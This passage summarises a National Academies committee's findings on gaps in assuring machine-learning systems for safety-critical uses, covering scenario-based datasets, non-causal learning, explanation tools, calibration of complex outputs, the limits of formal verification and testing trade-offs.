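Some of the gaps are in the data. Most machine-learning research starts from existing data, whereas safety engineers need to specify what to collect and why. Safety-critical tasks also have few public datasets. The National Academies want each such dataset to include a breakdown of its task into scenarios, with how much harm a failure could cause in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs, so a detector that is safe only if heavy rain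 is rare would fail.

Ideally, developers could guarantee that everything a model has learned has a causal basis. Some research methods aim at this, but they often need data from controlled interventions, which may be difficult to obtain in safety-critical work. In their agenda, the National Academies therefore ask for practical ways to prevent models from learning non-causal relationships, "or at least" to detect them.

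The National Academies compare explanations to debuggers, the tools programmers use to step through faulty code. The comparison is apt, since a debugger is very useful for tracking down a problem, but nobody accepts a debugging session as proof that a program has no faults. They add that explanations take a lot of labour and that developers need methods that work at a larger scale. They don't say how often explanations find errors that nobody suspected, which is what an assessor most needs to know.

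Confidence estimates are another weak point. Standard methods can calibrate a single probability, such as the chance that an image shows a pedestrian. But a self-driving car also has to predict the paths of everyone around it, and a medical system may have to outline a tumour. Engineers have no general way to express uncertainty about outputs like these and calibrate it case by case. An assessor should therefore ask for calibration results on the output that the rest of the system uses, instead of accepting a good result on a simpler one.

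A National Academies committee judged formal verification methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that real perception systems use. Verifiers have improved since the 2023 competition that the committee's report drew on, though the image problems in the 2026 competition were still small. The committee also saw no feasible way to extend existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

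The committee also found major gaps in the science and everyday practice of testing. Greater accuracy may make a whole system slower, less robust or less secure, and the National Academies found that engineers understand these trade-offs poorly.
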